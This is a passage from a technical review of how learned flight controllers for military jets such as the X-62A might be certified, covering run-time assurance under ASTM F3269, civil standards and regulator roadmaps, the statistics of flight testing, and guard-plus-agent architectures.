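Rowanhill and colleagues worked on a generic design rather than a particular aircraft, and they did not submit their safety argument to an airworthiness authority for approval. They also ran out of time to analyse sections 4 and 6, which they describe as related to systems and control behaviour. Those sections matter a great deal for an agent that flies the aircraft. The argument holds only while the network and filter have uninterrupted control, so it no longer applies once a safety trip disconnects them.

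The study therefore describes a possible military route but doesn't show that anyone has completed it. It builds on work from 2017 by Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang, who showed that a simple adaptive controller with a switch to a trusted backup could satisfy the handbook's criteria.

### Bounding a complex function under ASTM F3269

The civil standard closest to the X-62A's arrangement is F3269, which the standards body ASTM first issued in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to a "complex function", meaning any hardware or software not developed to accepted aviation standards. Examples include a learned controller and a computer designed for a car.

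The architecture is a version of Simplex, with a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function as the backup. It adds a fourth trusted part, an input manager, which checks incoming data partly by comparing independent measurements. The recovery function can be a person, so the standard can accommodate a safety pilot.

Like the X-62A's nested limits, the standard separates the threshold at which the monitor acts from the bound that the aircraft must never cross. If the monitor trips at 6.8 g and the bound is 9 g, a peak of 7.5 g means that the safeguard worked, while a peak of 9.1 g means that it failed, however badly the agent behaved.

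*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the thinking behind the standard's 2021 revision. The team includes an FAA software specialist and the chair of the group that wrote the revision. The trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. If an error by the flight controller could destroy the aircraft, its monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the most demanding level. Developers still have to do the expensive assurance work, but they do it on simpler software that can stay the same when the agent changes.

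They also require designers to check that, in every condition in which the agent may fly, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the agent to fly there. By this test, the Guardrails filter on the X-62A has a gap in inverted flight, because its backup manoeuvre assumes that the jet is upright. The XQ-58A's limiters had a gap when a hard pull was combined with a fast roll.

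In return, a developer can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, run-time assurance keeps the operation safe by bounding complex flight controllers. They warn that it is easy to mistake it for a way of certifying those controllers.

F3269 covers learned flight control, and its appendices include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an uncrewed aircraft's controls. But the committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft and says only that it "may" apply to aspects of crewed ones. Following it is also not enough for certification, because the developer has to use it to write requirements for a particular aircraft, verify them and persuade the regulator.

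### Where the civil rules stand

Civil aviation engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, B for hazardous ones, C for major, D for minor and E for those with no effect on safety. Primary flight control on a large crewed aircraft is normally level A.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing the first aviation standard for developing machine-learned systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. The network must not change in service, and developers can't use the standard for anything above level C. The first issue therefore excludes an agent trained by reinforcement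 learning to fly a fighter, because of both its training method and its level.

The standard, ED-324, is also late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A paper on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue, for which EUROCAE lists no date.

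Europe's regulator, EASA, has gone further, though only at the proposal stage. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) describes them as a generic framework that covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) did not include it when listing its recent work for a conference in September.

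The draft of EASA's latest Concept Paper, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026), includes reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Both are directly relevant to aircraft like the XQ-58A. But a concept paper is guidance that may lead to rules, and the comment period ended only in August.

The US FAA's roadmap commits the agency to building experience with less critical systems first. Its three examples of likely uses are solving equations that would otherwise be too slow to solve in real time, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the surroundings; flight control is not among them. The FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems "might be possible" in three to five years, that is, between 2027 and 2029.

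The roadmap is less strict for small uncrewed aircraft, suggesting that level D could be enough even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. A learned controller could therefore gain civil approval on a small drone well before it does on an airliner.

Researchers have begun to study level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) bases its case on three "overarching properties", which are meant for systems where line-by-line tracing doesn't work. Developers have to show intent (they have specified the right behaviour), correctness (the system does what they specified) and innocuity (anything else it does is acceptably harmless). The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. The runway study covers networks trained by supervised learning, so developers can compare each output with a right answer. In a dogfight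 there may be no single right answer to compare with, because several moves may be good or none may be.

### How many flights would be enough

If engineers can't inspect a network for unintended behaviour, could they just fly it until everyone is satisfied? Suppose it fails on a fraction p of flights, independently each time. The chance of N flights without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

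(1 − p)^N = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives the 3/N rule used earlier when N is large. For the 21 flights without a failure in the ACE example, the rule gives an upper bound of about 14.3 per cent, close to the exact 13.3 per cent in the previous section.

The same reasoning applies to flight hours. To show that failures occur less than once in H hours, a team needs about 3H hours without a failure. The table assumes a fleet of six test jets, as in the VENOM programme, each flying 300 hours a year.

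| Failure rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Time for six jets |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 1.7 years |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 1,700 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 1.7 million years |

The usual target for an airliner's systems is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fighter's target may be less strict, but even a rate of one per million hours is too low to demonstrate by testing. Rowanhill and colleagues put the testing required even higher, at "hundreds of billions of hours", but the study they cite for this is about the miles driverless cars would have to cover.

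Engineers don't prove conventional flight software statistically either. They accept it because they can trace its requirements, review its code and measure its test coverage. Most of that evidence is missing for a network, so the statistics are a bigger problem.

Retraining raises the upper bound on an agent's failure rate. If the 21 flights had been spread evenly over seven versions of an agent, each version would have flown three times, and its failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent. For a version that has flown once, the bound is 95 per cent. A team can count earlier flights towards a new version only if it has some reason, such as the results of regression tests, to think that the new version behaves like the old one. In its roadmap, the FAA accepts that designers will retrain their systems on data from service, but expects them to assure the safety of each new version.

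A thousand computers running at ten times real speed would simulate 3 million flight hours in less than two weeks. But every run would have the same errors in its aircraft model, and more runs wouldn't reveal them.

### Controllers that keep learning in flight

These calculations assume that an agent stays the same during a flight. The FAA calls such a system "learned AI" and one that keeps adapting in service "learning AI". For a controller that keeps learning, engineers would have to show that learning will never produce a dangerous version.

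NASA approached this gradually with the modified F-15B described in the first section. In 1999 the aircraft flew with networks trained beforehand, which only estimated how it would respond to its controls. By 2003 the networks were updating those estimates in flight, but the flight controls still did not make full use of them, according to Emami and colleagues. In 2006 NASA began flights in which a learning network helped to shape the commands themselves.

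That was when the occasional rolling oscillations appeared. In response, the engineers changed the network's inputs, added a term that kept its weights from growing too large, and added dead zones in which it ignored small errors. Results reported in 2009 showed clear improvement. In general, a network that learns quickly also reacts strongly, and it can drive the control surfaces to their limits or set off motions that the designers' model left out. In its next programme, NASA therefore looked for adaptive controllers simple enough to verify.

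The idea has since been tried again on a crewed jet. Lockheed Martin announced in *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* that a system called SAFE had adjusted the X-62A's control behaviour during flight, and that the next version would correct errors through online learning. The company published no measurements of how far the behaviour changed or whether any adjustment made the aircraft harder to fly. The X-62A's safety trips make it a sensible aircraft for these tests, but flying safely with those trips in place is again evidence for a test clearance, not for approval to enter service.

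Civil authorities have mostly postponed deciding how to certify systems that keep learning in service. The first issue of ED-324 excludes such learning, and the FAA considers it a research topic that may need new regulations, for example repeated certification during an aircraft's life.

### Guard or agent

Since nobody can yet prove that a large agent is safe, many engineers propose to certify the guard around it instead. Cofer argues that unexpected behavior in the network is acceptable as long as the architecture stops it from affecting safety. The proofs by Slagel and colleagues support this approach for simple cases, since they hold for any agent that stays below a known top speed.

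Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the idea on an aircraft moving along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images. The team deliberately trained it badly, on morning images only, then ran it in the afternoon. Monitors that used GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors detected the drift and slowed or stopped the aircraft.

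The same presentation raises the main objection. A guard is worth having only if it is easier to verify than the network, and it may not be. On a runway, the guard could stop the aircraft, but a fighter's guard has to predict how the jet would escape a steep dive or avoid colliding with another manoeuvring jet. As these predictions become more complicated, the guard becomes harder to verify.

The FAA also asks in its roadmap whether designers have built the right model into the monitor, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't flying the aircraft all the time. A reasonable answer to the last question is that a backup that levels the wings can keep a jet safe but can't intercept anything. The other two questions have to be answered for each aircraft.

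The quality of the agent still matters even with a good guard, as a simple calculation shows. If the guard's failures are independent of the agent's, then

rate of accidents = rate at which the agent needs rescuing × chance that a rescue fails

Suppose the target is one accident per million hours. If the agent needs rescuing every 10 hours, no more than one rescue in 100,000 may fail, and a team relying on tests alone would need 300,000 successful rescues to show this. If the agent needs rescuing only once in 1,000 hours, one rescue in 1,000 may fail, and 3,000 successful rescues would be enough. The team would also have to show that the agent needs rescuing this rarely. For that, 3,000 hours without a rescue would be enough, which six jets could fly in under two years.

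So a guard and a moderately reliable agent can together meet a target that flight testing could never confirm for the agent alone. The weak point is the assumption that the guard and the agent fail independently. The guard may have to intervene mostly in the situations that are hardest for it, such as a fast roll at low speed. Retraining the agent can also change how often the guard has to intervene, even if the guard stays the same.

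Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, propose working on both the agent and the guard. Before flight, a search program looks for failures in quick, simple simulations and confirms them in slower, more realistic ones. During flight, a monitor calculates where the aircraft could go over the next few seconds and switches to a backup if any of those places is unsafe. The system also records situations unlike those in training, which the designers use to improve the agent. The framework is a proposal with early results from a toy problem, but it avoids depending entirely on either the guard or the agent.

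Combining the agent with a guard doesn't help with hazards that the guard can't detect. If the guard has no rule against flying too close behind another jet, the agent's failure rate has to meet the whole safety target for that hazard. In the X-62A, a safety pilot can catch many such cases. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role with proper alerts, training and the means to recover. A single-seat fighter pilot who is busy with a battle may not have such a role, and an uncrewed jet that loses its data link has no pilot who can intervene.
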